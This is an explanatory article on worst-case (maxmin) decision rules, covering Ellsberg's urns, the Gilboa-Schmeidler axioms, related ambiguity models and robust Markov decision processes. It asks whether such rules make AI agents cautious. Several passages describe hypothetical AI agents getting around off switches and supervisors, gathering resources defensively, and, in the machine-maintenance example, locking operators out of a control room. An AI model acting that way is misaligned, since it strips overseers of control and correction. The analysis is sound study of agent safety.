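# Worst-case decision rules over sets of models, and whether they make AI agents cautious

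## Unknown odds and the rule of judging by the worst case

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses among actions, should choose when it cannot foresee the results. The usual method gives each possible result a utility, which measures how much the agent values it, and a probability. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each result's utility multiplied by its probability, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Worst-case decision rules are for an agent that lacks these probabilities, or has several versions of them and no good reason to trust one above the rest. The agent keeps all the versions, calculates each action's expected utility under every one, and judges the action by the lowest result.

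The statistician Abraham Wald built the first general theory of such choices. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing what share of the units is defective. Checking every unit would cost too much, so the inspector decides based on a sample. Each possible share of defective units is a *model*, a full account of how the world responds to the agent's actions, giving probabilities for observations and rewards. The inspector's plan is a *policy*, a rule that says what the agent does after every possible history. A policy might begin, "Draw ten units, accept the lot if at most one is bad, otherwise draw ten more." The expected utility can be calculated from a model and a policy, but the inspector doesn't know which model is correct.

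### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. *Risk* has known probabilities, as with a fair die. Knight thought no number could measure the other kind, which arises when there are no statistics or symmetries to base probabilities on, or when the event is one of a kind.

Many later theorists doubted that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes any difference to how people act. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had shown how to infer probabilities from a person's bets. For example, someone who will risk at most $2 to win $1 by betting against an event behaves as if its probability were one third. If all of a person's bets are consistent with one another, every uncertainty that person faces can be treated as risk, whether or not any statistics exist. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, looked for bets that sensible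 people make but that don't fit any probabilities. He described two such cases in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. One contains exactly 50 red balls, and the other may contain any number from 0 to 100. A bet pays 100 dollars if the ball drawn is the colour named in the bet, and nothing otherwise. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred to draw from the urn with 50 red balls whether they were betting on red or on black.

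Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the puzzle in terms of prices, treating utility as proportional to money. If a person assigns probability *q* to red in the unknown urn, the bet on red is worth 100*q* dollars and the bet on black 100(1 − *q*), which add up to 100 for any *q*. Suppose the person would pay 50 dollars for either bet on the known urn, but only 40 for either bet on the unknown one. The two prices for the unknown urn add up to 80, so no single *q* can explain both. For example, a *q* of 0.4 explains the price of the red bet but makes the black bet worth 60.

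A range of values for *q* can make the known urn the better choice for either colour. If *q* can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that range, both bets on the unknown urn are worth 0 dollars, red because *q* could be 0 and black because *q* could be 1. Both bets on the known urn are still worth 50. The full range is severe, since the agent would pay nothing to bet on the unknown urn. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 gives each of those bets a value of 40 dollars, as in the example. Evidence plausibly narrows the range. Ellsberg found that people who first drew two balls from the unknown urn, and got one of each colour, would pay somewhat more to bet on it, though still much less than for the known urn.

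Ellsberg's other case uses one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each winning bet again pays 100 dollars.

| The bet wins on | Expected payoff over all possible mixtures | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 to 66.7 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 to 100 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

People commonly choose red over black, but black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. The last column gives the same order. No single probability distribution can produce this order, because adding yellow as a winning colour raises the value of the red and black bets by the same amount, so it cannot reverse their order.

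Ellsberg's urn examples make a good case that a reasonable person can choose without settling on a single probability, but a much weaker case that such a person should judge by the lowest expected payoff. Ellsberg put imaginary bets to colleagues, who were not a representative sample and had no money at stake. He wanted to know whether careful people would take back their choices once they saw the conflict with Savage's axioms. Some, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, had never violated the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, thought it over and stood by choices that violated them. Ellsberg called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly", which makes it hard to dismiss as a slip. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which is not what people would do if they judged by the lowest expected payoff.

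Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for what distinguishes the unknown urn from the known one. He traced it to the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of a person's information, and he expected to find it in the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. Ambiguity now commonly means uncertainty for which the agent has no single probability it is entitled to use. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for options with known odds over otherwise similar options with unknown odds. It differs from *risk aversion*, which is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected amount. The person in the price example shows ambiguity aversion but no risk aversion, because they pay 50 dollars for an even chance of 100 but only 40 for the bet on the unknown urn.

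### The rule in symbols

Write *M* for the *ambiguity set*, the set of models that the agent treats as possible without weighting them. Write π for a policy and *U* for the utility of everything that happens. The rule is then to choose

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}[U].$$

To apply the expression, an agent computes each policy's expected utility under every model in the set and keeps the lowest figure for each policy. It then chooses the policy whose lowest figure is highest. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*, after the paper of that name in which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences.

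If the set holds a single model, taking the minimum has no effect and the rule is ordinary expected utility. Adding models to the set can lower a policy's score but never raise it. Kosoy points out that adding a blend of two models already in the set changes nothing, since the expected utility under the blend lies between the expected utilities under the two models.

The policy may also involve chance, which can make a large difference. Someone free to pick the colour could toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black. The chance of winning on the unknown urn is then ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is one half for every *q*, so the urn is worth 50 dollars again. Ellsberg recognized this strategy and prevented it by never letting people choose both the colour and the urn.

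### Worst expectation and worst outcome

An older, cruder rule ranks options by their worst possible outcome. It cannot explain how people choose between Ellsberg's urn bets, because each bet might pay nothing and the rule therefore rates them all equally bad. Ellsberg rejected it for this reason. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their lowest *average* utility under any model in the set, so good outcomes still count in proportion to their probability within each model.

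An example from *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, shows the difference. The owner of a large public facility can protect it against natural disasters at one of five levels, which cost 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 million dollars. There are five scenarios of increasing severity. In the worst, an unprotected facility suffers 16 million dollars in damage, while the top level of protection prevents all damage in every scenario. The paper gives the costs and the damage but no probabilities. The table adds probabilities in two ways and shows the total of cost and damage in millions of dollars.

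| Protection | Expected total, all five scenarios equally likely | Worst expected total, if the worst disaster has at most a 20% chance | Total in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 10.4 | 16 |
| Low | 6.0 | 9.4 | 15 |
| Medium | 6.2 | 9.2 | 14 |
| High | 7.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An owner who judges by the worst outcome buys the very high level, although it beats the others in only one of the five scenarios. If the scenarios are equally likely, the low level is cheapest on average. Under the maxmin rule, the owner buys the high level, which has the lowest figure in the column for that rule. The ambiguity set here contains every model that gives the worst disaster a chance between 0 and 20 percent and divides the rest among the other scenarios in any proportion. The owner would choose the very high level only if the set allowed the worst disaster a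 chance of more than six in seven.

The two rules give the same result when the set contains every probability distribution. Such a set includes the distribution that makes the worst outcome certain, so the worst expectation equals the value of the worst outcome. The unknown urn, with its full range from 0 to 1, was an example. How pessimistic a maxmin agent is in practice therefore depends a great deal on the size of the set it is given.

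### The imagined adversary

A maximum followed by a minimum has the form of a game in which the agent moves first and a hostile opponent then picks the model in the set that is worst for the agent. Economists call this opponent "nature", and writers on infra-Bayesianism, a recent branch of AI theory, call it "Murphy".

The picture goes back to Wald, who outlined his theory in 1939 and recognised its connection with John von Neumann's theory of games in 1945. In his 1950 book, Nature picks the true probability distribution, the experimenter picks a policy, and the stake is the experimenter's expected loss, which Wald calls "risk" (a different use of the word from Knight's). Because the stake is an average, Wald's rule is a worst-expectation rule in the sense above. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Statistical game*, a modern version of this game is central to H-infinity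 control, a method for designing automatic controllers.

Wald granted that one can hardly say that Nature wants to hurt the experimenter, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. Kosoy treats this imagined opponent as a mathematical way to represent aversion to the part of the uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

The unknown urn shows why the adversary shouldn't be taken literally. The agent scores the red bet as if every ball were black, and the black bet as if every ball were red. These assumptions can't both be true of one urn, and the agent believes neither. It uses them only to compute the two scores separately. A person who believed that an enemy had filled the urn with black balls would gladly bet on black.

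### Why AI researchers care

An AI agent that plans far ahead could use money, computing power and influence to pursue almost any final goal. A system built to cure a disease and one built to prove theorems could both do more with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. This tendency for very different goals to require the same intermediate steps is called *instrumental convergence*. Theorems support versions of the idea under particular assumptions, but how far it holds for real systems is disputed. If it holds widely, a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal could end up competing with people for resources. An off switch or a supervisor may not be enough protection, because such an agent would have reason to get around them. This is why a decision rule that itself makes the agent cautious is desirable.

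Ambiguity aversion might make an AI agent show restraint, since an agent that avoids the unknown urn might also avoid a plan nobody has tried. But *restraint* can mean several kinds of conduct. Consider an AI agent that runs a regional power grid. It might avoid new or drastic acts, such as using a switching pattern that no operator has used before. It might stay close to trusted behaviour and run the grid as its engineers always have, which could include a drastic but familiar step such as blacking out a whole district in an emergency. Or it might hand the decision over to a *mentor*, a human or trusted policy that chooses in its place and might order something quite new. An argument that the rule produces one of these kinds of restraint doesn't show that it produces the others.

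The opposite suspicion is that the rule leads to *defensive resource acquisition*, in which an agent gathers resources or control only to improve its worst-case result. The grid agent might buy up spare generators and fuel, or lock outsiders out of its software, because each step leaves it better off under the worst model in its set.

The formula contains no term for novelty, deference or resources, so any tendency towards them has to come from the models in the set and the options open to the agent. The two worked examples already give different results. Someone who declines a bet on the unknown urn keeps the money under every model in the set, so the rule favours declining. The owner of the facility faces a worst expected cost of 10.4 million dollars from doing nothing, so the rule favours spending six million on protection, where equal odds would have justified only one million. Whether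 the rule makes an AI agent hold back therefore depends largely on whether holding back is safe under every model, like declining the bet, or risks a large loss, like leaving the facility unprotected.

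## Maxmin expected utility: the axioms and what they commit an agent to

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; published as a journal article in 1989) gives the worst-case rule a firmer basis than its apparent prudence. The paper lists conditions on an agent's preferences and proves that an agent meets them exactly when it follows the maxmin rule for some set of probability distributions. Anyone who rejects the rule must therefore reject at least one of the conditions.

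### Acts and axioms

The theorem concerns a single choice. A *state* specifies whatever the agent is uncertain about, such as the colour of the next ball from an urn. A *lottery* gives outcomes with known probabilities. An *act* *f* assigns a lottery *f*(*s*) to each state *s*. For example, the bet on red is the act that pays 100 dollars in the state "red" and nothing in "black". A *constant act* assigns the same lottery to every state.

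The mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*g* of two acts gives, in each state *s*, the lottery *f*(*s*) with probability α and *g*(*s*) with probability 1 − α. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between the red and black bets produces an equal mixture of the two.

*f* ≽ *g* means that the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*, *f* ≻ *g* that it likes *f* more, and *f* ∼ *g* that it is indifferent between them. Except where noted in the table, the axioms apply to all acts *f*, *g* and *h* and to every α strictly between 0 and 1.

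| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | *f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*; if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h* | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences don't run in circles. |
| Certainty-independence | *f* ≻ *g* if and only if α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≻ α*g* + (1 − α)*h*, for constant *h* | Mixing both acts with the same constant act leaves their order unchanged. |
| Continuity | If *f* ≻ *g* ≻ *h*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≻ *g* ≻ β*f* + (1 − β)*h* for some α and β | No act is so good or so bad that the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. |
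| Monotonicity | If *f*(*s*) ≽ *g*(*s*) in every state *s*, then *f* ≽ *g* | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If *f* ∼ *g*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*g* ≽ *f* | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. |
| Non-degeneracy | *f* ≻ *g* for some *f* and *g* | The agent isn't indifferent to everything. |

The first five axioms hold if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a non-empty, closed and convex set *C* of probability distributions over the states such that

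$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

*C* is the ambiguity set for this one-step problem, and economists call its members *priors*. "Convex" means that *C* contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its boundary. The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If the sixth axiom holds, *C* is unique too. Without that axiom, the agent might be indifferent between all acts, and then any set would fit its preferences.

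### Why the agent likes hedges

Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, in which *h* may be any act. The unknown urn shows what this rules out. Suppose utility is proportional to money and the share of red balls, *q*, may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The red bet is worth 40 dollars to the agent, so it prefers a sure 45. Now mix each option equally with the black bet. The red bet becomes an even chance of 100 dollars whether the ball is red or black, which is worth 50. The sure 45 becomes an act with an expected payoff of 22.5 dollars if the ball is red and 72.5 if it is black, and its lowest expectation, at *q* = 0.6, is 42.5. The agent now prefers the mixture containing the red bet, which violates ordinary independence.

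The reversal happens because the black bet pays exactly when the red one doesn't, so it hedges the red bet but can't hedge a sure sum. A constant act can't hedge anything, so mixing the same two options equally with a sure 20 dollars keeps their original order, with 30 for the red bet and 32.5 for the sure sum. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to ordinary independence because it doesn't account for hedging, and they also think people find it easier to picture a mixture with a constant than with an arbitrary act.

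Uncertainty aversion covers the cases that certainty-independence leaves open. For example, the agent is indifferent between the red and black bets but strictly prefers their mixture to either. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, describe the axiom as a preference for smoothing utility across states. This smoothing is unusual because the person who takes the mixture still ends up with either 100 dollars or nothing. The hedge removes only the dependence on the unknown *q*.

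The theorem uses lotteries with known odds to define mixtures, but Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues derive the same rule without assuming any known probabilities. Their acts assign prizes rather than lotteries to states, and they measure utility by what compensates for a loss. If moving from prize *a*₁ to *a*₂ on one event exactly makes up for a fixed loss on another, and so does moving from *a*₂ to *a*₃, the two moves are equal steps in utility. They use a sequence of such steps to define what it means for an act to lie "halfway" between two others.

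### Why the axioms produce a minimum

Certainty-independence restricted to constant acts is the ordinary independence axiom for lotteries, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utility function *u*. Continuity then implies that every act has a constant act the agent likes equally well. We can write an act as a list *a* of utilities, one for each state, and define *I*(*a*) as the utility of the equally good constant act.

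Gilboa and Schmeidler show that *I* has four properties:

- Raising an entry in the list never lowers *I*, by monotonicity.
- Multiplying every entry by the same positive number multiplies *I* by that number, by certainty-independence.
- Adding the same number to every entry adds it to *I*, also by certainty-independence.
- *I*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *I*(*a*) + *I*(*b*), by uncertainty aversion together with the properties above.

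The second and fourth properties make *I* a concave function, and a concave function is the lower envelope of the planes that touch it from above. Each plane is a weighted sum of the entries in the list. The planes pass through the origin because of the second property, their weights add up to one because of the third, and no weight is negative because of the first. Non-negative weights that add up to one are probabilities. Every plane is therefore an expected utility under some prior, and *I* is the lowest of them. For the unknown urn, with utility *r* if the ball is red and *b* if it is black, there are two planes:

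$$I(r,b)=\min\{\,0.4r+0.6b,\ \ 0.6r+0.4b\,\}.$$

If the fourth inequality were reversed, so that the agent disliked hedging, the same argument would give a maximum instead of a minimum. So the rule's pessimism comes entirely from the uncertainty-aversion axiom.

### Rules that resemble it

Several other rules also lower the value of uncertain options. The table gives each rule's price, in dollars, for the red bet with a $100 prize and, for the unknown urn only, with a $1,000 prize.

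| Rule | Known urn | Unknown urn | Unknown urn, prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with concave utility | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 50 | 40 | 400 |
| Smooth ambiguity preferences | 50 | 49.5 | 495 |
| Penalty on distance from a reference model | 50 | 38 | 69 |
| Conditional value at risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent assumes even odds on both urns, and its utility is the square root of the payoff. An even chance of 100 dollars then has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 dollars for certain. Concave utility expresses risk aversion, which lowers both prices equally, so it can't explain a preference for the known urn. An agent can be risk-averse and also prefer the known urn. With the square-root utility and the range from 0.4 to 0.6, a maxmin agent would pay 25 dollars for the known urn and 16 for the unknown one.

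With *smooth ambiguity preferences*, proposed by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, the agent computes an expected utility under every model, applies a concave function to each result and averages them using a weight on each model. The table gives the models *q* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6 equal weight and again uses a square root as the function. A much more sharply curved function, −e^(−*x*), lowers the price to 40.7, close to the maxmin price. Every model still affects the result, but the agent needs weights on the models, and the maxmin rule was meant for an agent that has none.

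The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead start from one reference model *m*₀. The imagined adversary may choose any other model, but the agent's score then includes a charge that grows with the distance from *m*₀:

$$\min_{m}\ \bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{m}[U]+\theta\,R(m\,\|\,m_0)\bigr\}.$$

Here *R* is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and θ sets the size of the penalty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, give a general formula with a penalty for each distribution. The maxmin rule is the case in which the penalty is zero for distributions in the set and prohibitively large for all others.

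The table assumes even odds in the reference model, a θ of 100, and no doubts about the known urn. For a prize of 100 dollars, the worst-case *q* is 0.27. For a prize of 1,000, the possible loss is much larger than the penalty, so the worst-case *q* falls almost to zero and the price rises only to 69. This agent grows more pessimistic as the stakes rise, which violates certainty-independence, whereas a maxmin agent's price stays at 40 percent of the prize. The penalized score ranks acts exactly as ordinary expected utility under *m*₀ does with the utility function −e^(−*U*/θ). We therefore can't tell from choices about the unknown urn alone whether such an agent distrusts its model or is simply more averse to risk.

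*Conditional value at risk* is a measure from finance, the average loss in the worst share *k* of cases. Suppose the losses 0, 10, 20 and 50 are equally likely. The average over the worst half is 35. Now let an adversary change the probabilities without more than doubling any of them. The most harmful change gives probability one half to the loss of 50 and one half to the loss of 20, and the expected loss is again 35. This holds in general, for a loss *L* and a known distribution *P*:

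$$\mathrm{CVaR}_k(L)=\max_{Q\,\le\,P/k}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L].$$

The maximum is over all distributions *Q* that give no event more than 1/*k* times its probability under *P*. In the table, *k* is one half and the agent is sure that both urns have even odds. The bets pay nothing in the worst half of cases, so the agent values them at zero. A maxmin agent that knew nothing about *q* would also price them at zero.

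### What the set means

An agent that looks only at the worst half of cases thus has an ambiguity set even though it faces no ambiguity. The theorem allows this because it derives the set from the agent's preferences, without reference to the agent's information. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, warns that the set can overstate or understate the doubt in an agent's beliefs. It overstates the doubt when, as here, a single distribution would account for all the choices. It understates the doubt when, for example, an agent considers every *q* from 0 to 1 possible and gives 60 percent weight to the lowest expected payoff and 40 percent to the highest. That agent pays 40 dollars for either bet on the unknown urn, as if it thought *q* lay between 0.4 and 0.6 and judged by the minimum.

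Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, separate the two ingredients by making the information part of the model. The agent learns that the true distribution lies in a set *P*, and it applies the maxmin rule to a possibly smaller set φ(*P*). Under their full list of axioms the smaller set is

$$\varphi(P)=(1-\varepsilon)\{s(P)\}+\varepsilon P,$$

where *s*(*P*) is a central point of *P* called the Steiner point and ε, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's aversion to imprecise information. The value of an act is then ε times its lowest expected utility over *P* plus 1 − ε times its expected utility at the centre. An ε of zero gives ordinary expected utility, and an ε of one gives the minimum over everything the information allows.

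Suppose one agent knows nothing about the urn and has an ε of 0.2, while another has good evidence that *q* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and has an ε of 1. Both apply the maxmin rule to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and pay 40 dollars. If the first agent then receives the second one's evidence, its range shrinks to 0.48–0.52 and its price rises to 48 dollars. Agents that start with identical sets can therefore behave differently once one of them learns something.

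The theorem derives the set of models from an agent's preferences, but a designer has to choose the set before the agent has any preferences. A designer who includes every model that the evidence leaves open, and then takes the minimum, has chosen an ε of 1, perhaps without meaning to. Choosing a smaller ε raises another difficulty, because the centre depends on how the designer divides up the states. Gajdos and colleagues point out that their agent may value a bet on one of two colours in unknown proportions differently from a bet on one of four. With an ε of 0.2, the agent values the first bet at 40 dollars and the second at 20, although in both cases the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. Nehring considers the idea of a neutral centre ill-conceived for this reason. The objection seems right when a programmer has chosen the categories that serve as the agent's states, and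 less serious when the evidence singles out a best estimate.

One later derivation does let the set represent belief. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give the agent two rankings based on one set of priors. The first ranks *f* above *g* only if *f* has at least as high an expected utility under every prior, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second is the maxmin ranking, which is complete. According to *Objective rationality* (2016), the "consistency" axiom gives the rankings the same utility function, and the "caution" axiom gives them the same probabilities, which are those the agent finds plausible. Caution requires the agent to choose a constant act over an uncertain one unless the uncertain act has at least as high an expected utility under every prior. The set then represents belief alone, but only because caution fixes the agent's attitude to uncertainty at its most pessimistic.

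### All the weight on one prior

The economist John Harsanyi complained that the maximin principle lets the worst possibility govern a decision however unlikely it is. Maxmin expected utility avoids the simplest version of this complaint, since good outcomes count within each prior. But the complaint still applies to the priors themselves, because one that barely qualified for the set can alone determine the score.

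Critics often call the maxmin rule paranoid. Nehring replies that the agent doesn't believe the prior that gives the lowest expected utility, but he thinks the critics are partly right about how it behaves. If a problem has two states and every available act does at least as well in the second as in the first, the prior in the agent's set that gives the first state the most weight yields the lowest expectation for every act. The agent then chooses exactly as if it were certain of that prior.

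Suppose a machine fails with a probability between 1 and 30 percent, a failure costs 100, and a safeguard that costs 20 prevents all the damage. The safeguard is worth buying only if the chance of failure exceeds 20 percent. The maxmin agent buys it because its choice depends only on the worst case, 30 percent. It would do so even if the only evidence for probabilities above 20 percent were one doubtful report, so considering a range of probabilities does not make the decision robust here.

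Nehring would let the agent leave some options unranked. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ambiguity aversion ranks the options that unanimity leaves unranked. The agent prefers a sure amount to an uncertain act if the sure amount is at least γ times the act's lowest expectation plus 1 − γ times its highest. This is the maxmin rule at γ = 1, but any γ above one half is enough to produce Ellsberg's choices. But a machine must still act when its options are unranked, and Nehring doesn't supply a complete rule for choosing at intermediate values of γ.

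### The sure-thing principle

Savage's *sure-thing principle* holds that if two acts give the same result in some state, that shared result shouldn't affect which act the agent prefers. The common choices among Ellsberg's three-colour bets violate this principle. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that these choices are a mistake and not a rational response to ignorance. They count a choice as rational if people stand by it after someone explains its consequences. They think Ellsberg's choices pass this test only when the problem has a single step. When information arrives between decisions, an agent with these preferences may let sunk costs sway it or refuse free information.

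They also offer another explanation for the choices. People are right to avoid a bet whose odds an opponent may have rigged, and they carry the habit over to experiments in which nobody can rig anything. On this account, ambiguity aversion is sensible only when the other side can manipulate the odds. An AI agent that trades against strangers or defends a network often faces such opponents, but it would be making a mistake if it applied the same aversion to rainfall or metal fatigue.

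In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the test but disputes the verdict, because some people examine the consequences and still aren't ashamed of their choices. He argues that critics of those choices are then reporting their own tastes. The sure-thing principle is equivalent to a pair of conditions on choice over time: the agent decides by what can still happen, and it later carries out the plan it made at the start. Allowing every attitude to ambiguity requires relaxing at least one of these conditions. For example, an agent may turn down free information because it expects the information to lead it away from a plan it now prefers.

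The reply is a good defence of human beings, whose preferences nobody designed. It is less useful to someone building an agent, who can't appeal to the machine's tastes and has to decide which of the two conditions to weaken. The objection therefore shows that a one-step justification isn't enough for an agent that acts repeatedly, though it doesn't refute the rule.

### Constant acts can be drastic

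The theorem represents an act only as a list of lotteries, one for each state, and none of the axioms concerns what the agent physically does. If two acts have equally good lotteries in every state, monotonicity applied in both directions makes the agent indifferent between them, even if one is waiting and the other is something irreversible that nobody has tried. A designer can describe outcomes so that novelty or irreversibility lowers their utility, but then any caution about the drastic act comes from the utility function rather than from taking the minimum.

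The preference for certainty can even favour the drastic option. Suppose the grid agent gets a fault warning from a sensor that may not be working. Across its models, the chance of a false alarm ranges from 40 to 60 percent. Leaving the power on has a utility of 100 if the alarm is false and 0 if it is real. Blacking out the district has a utility of 45 either way. An expected-utility agent that puts the chance of a false alarm at 50 percent values leaving the power on at 50, so it does that. The maxmin agent values the same option at 40, its worst case, so it chooses the blackout, which is the constant act in this problem and keeps its value of 45 under every model.

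## Robust Markov decision processes: worst-case choice over many steps

In the blackout example, the grid agent made a single choice. An agent that acts repeatedly must also consider how each action changes its later choices. The usual framework for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the process is in some *state*, and the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. "State" here means the current situation, whereas earlier it meant whatever the agent was uncertain about. The probabilities of the possible new states, called *transition probabilities*, depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor λ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward *t* steps away counts $\lambda^t$ times as much as one received now.

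The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards, if the agent acts as well as it can. The Bellman equation computes it from the values of the states that may come next:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_{sa}}\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\lambda V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $p_{sa}$ is the distribution of the next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, and *r* is the reward. An agent that knows *V* needs to look only one step ahead.

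The equation needs exact transition probabilities, but people usually have to estimate them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities and that the estimates are often far from accurate. A *robust Markov decision process* therefore replaces each distribution $p_{sa}$ with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. Satia and Lave studied such processes in 1973. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2005, worked out when the ordinary theory carries over to them. The Bellman equation then gains an inner minimum:

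$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\lambda V(s')\bigr].$$

*Value iteration* solves this equation by repeated guessing. The agent starts with any guess for *V*, such as zero everywhere, and puts it into the right-hand side. It finds the lowest expectation over the set for each action, then takes the highest of these as its next guess. If two guesses differ by at most *d*, the next guesses differ by at most λ*d*, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot enlarge a difference. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution.

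### A machine that may break

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running a working machine gives a reward of 1 per step, and it keeps working with a probability *p* between 0.8 and 0.95. Once it breaks, the reward is 0 forever. Maintaining a working machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step and never breaks it. The discount factor is 0.9.

Always running the machine has value *V* = 1 + 0.9*pV*, so *V* = 1/(1 − 0.9*p*). Always maintaining it has value 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

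| Policy | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 3.57 | 5.26 | 6.90 |
| Always maintain | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An ordinary agent with the estimate *p* = 0.9 runs the machine. The robust agent values running at 3.57, so it maintains the machine. Running for one step and then maintaining is also worse than maintaining from the start, since its worst-case value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 4.6.

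Value iteration also shows how the choice depends on the number of steps left, because the *n*th guess, starting from zero, is the value of the machine with *n* steps to go. The first five guesses for the working machine are 1, 1.72, 2.24, 2.61 and 2.88, and all of them come from running it. From the sixth guess on, maintenance gives the higher value, and the guesses climb towards 5. A robust agent therefore runs the working machine when five or fewer steps are left and maintains it when more are left.

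The calculation is equally consistent with reading the maintenance as caution, because the agent gives up half its reward to avoid a danger it can't measure, and as self-protection, because the agent keeps something it will need later. If the second action were instead to lock the operators out of the control room, and this also halved the reward and prevented every breakdown, the agent would lock them out.

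### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation minimizes over transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This gives the right answer only if the ambiguity set contains every combination of those separate choices. A set with this property is *rectangular by state-action pair*. Under a weaker property, *rectangularity by state*, the imagined adversary still chooses separately at each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on one another.

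Ellsberg's unknown urn shows the difference between rectangularity by state-action pair and rectangularity by state. Treat the urn as a process with one state and two actions, betting on red and betting on black, where the share of red balls, *q*, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Rectangularity by state-action pair lets the adversary set *q* to 0.4 for the red bet and 0.6 for the black bet, as if each bet had its own urn. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets is then worth only 40 dollars, the same as either bet alone. Under rectangularity by state, *q* must be the same for both bets, so the coin toss is still worth 50 dollars.

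Randomising therefore helps when no single model is bad for all the actions. The benefit also depends on what the adversary knows. The usual convention, as stated in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025), is that the adversary knows the probabilities in the agent's policy but not the action the agent draws. Iyengar proves that, with rectangularity by state-action pair, the agent loses nothing by using only policies that neither randomise nor remember the past.

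The gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, give an example in which an even mixture of two actions earns ½ in the worst case and every deterministic policy earns 0. They still look for good deterministic policies, because a hospital could hardly choose treatments at random and pedestrians need to predict what a self-driving car will do.

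### When states share a cause

Neither kind of rectangularity allows for connections between different states, though one hidden cause often affects many of them. Abate and colleagues mention a drone that flies through uncertain wind. Suppose the drone must fly out and back, and completes a leg on time with probability 0.9 in a tailwind and 0.6 in a headwind. The wind blows steadily from the east or the west, so the drone has a tailwind one way and a headwind the other, and completes the trip on time with probability 0.54. A rectangular set also includes a headwind in both directions, which lowers the probability to 0.36. If an on-time delivery is worth 100 and sending a van is worth 45 for certain, the robust agent sends the van, even though the drone is worth 54 under either possible wind.

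A set that preserves such connections is much harder to compute with. For general sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is *NP-hard*. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, attribute the proof to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

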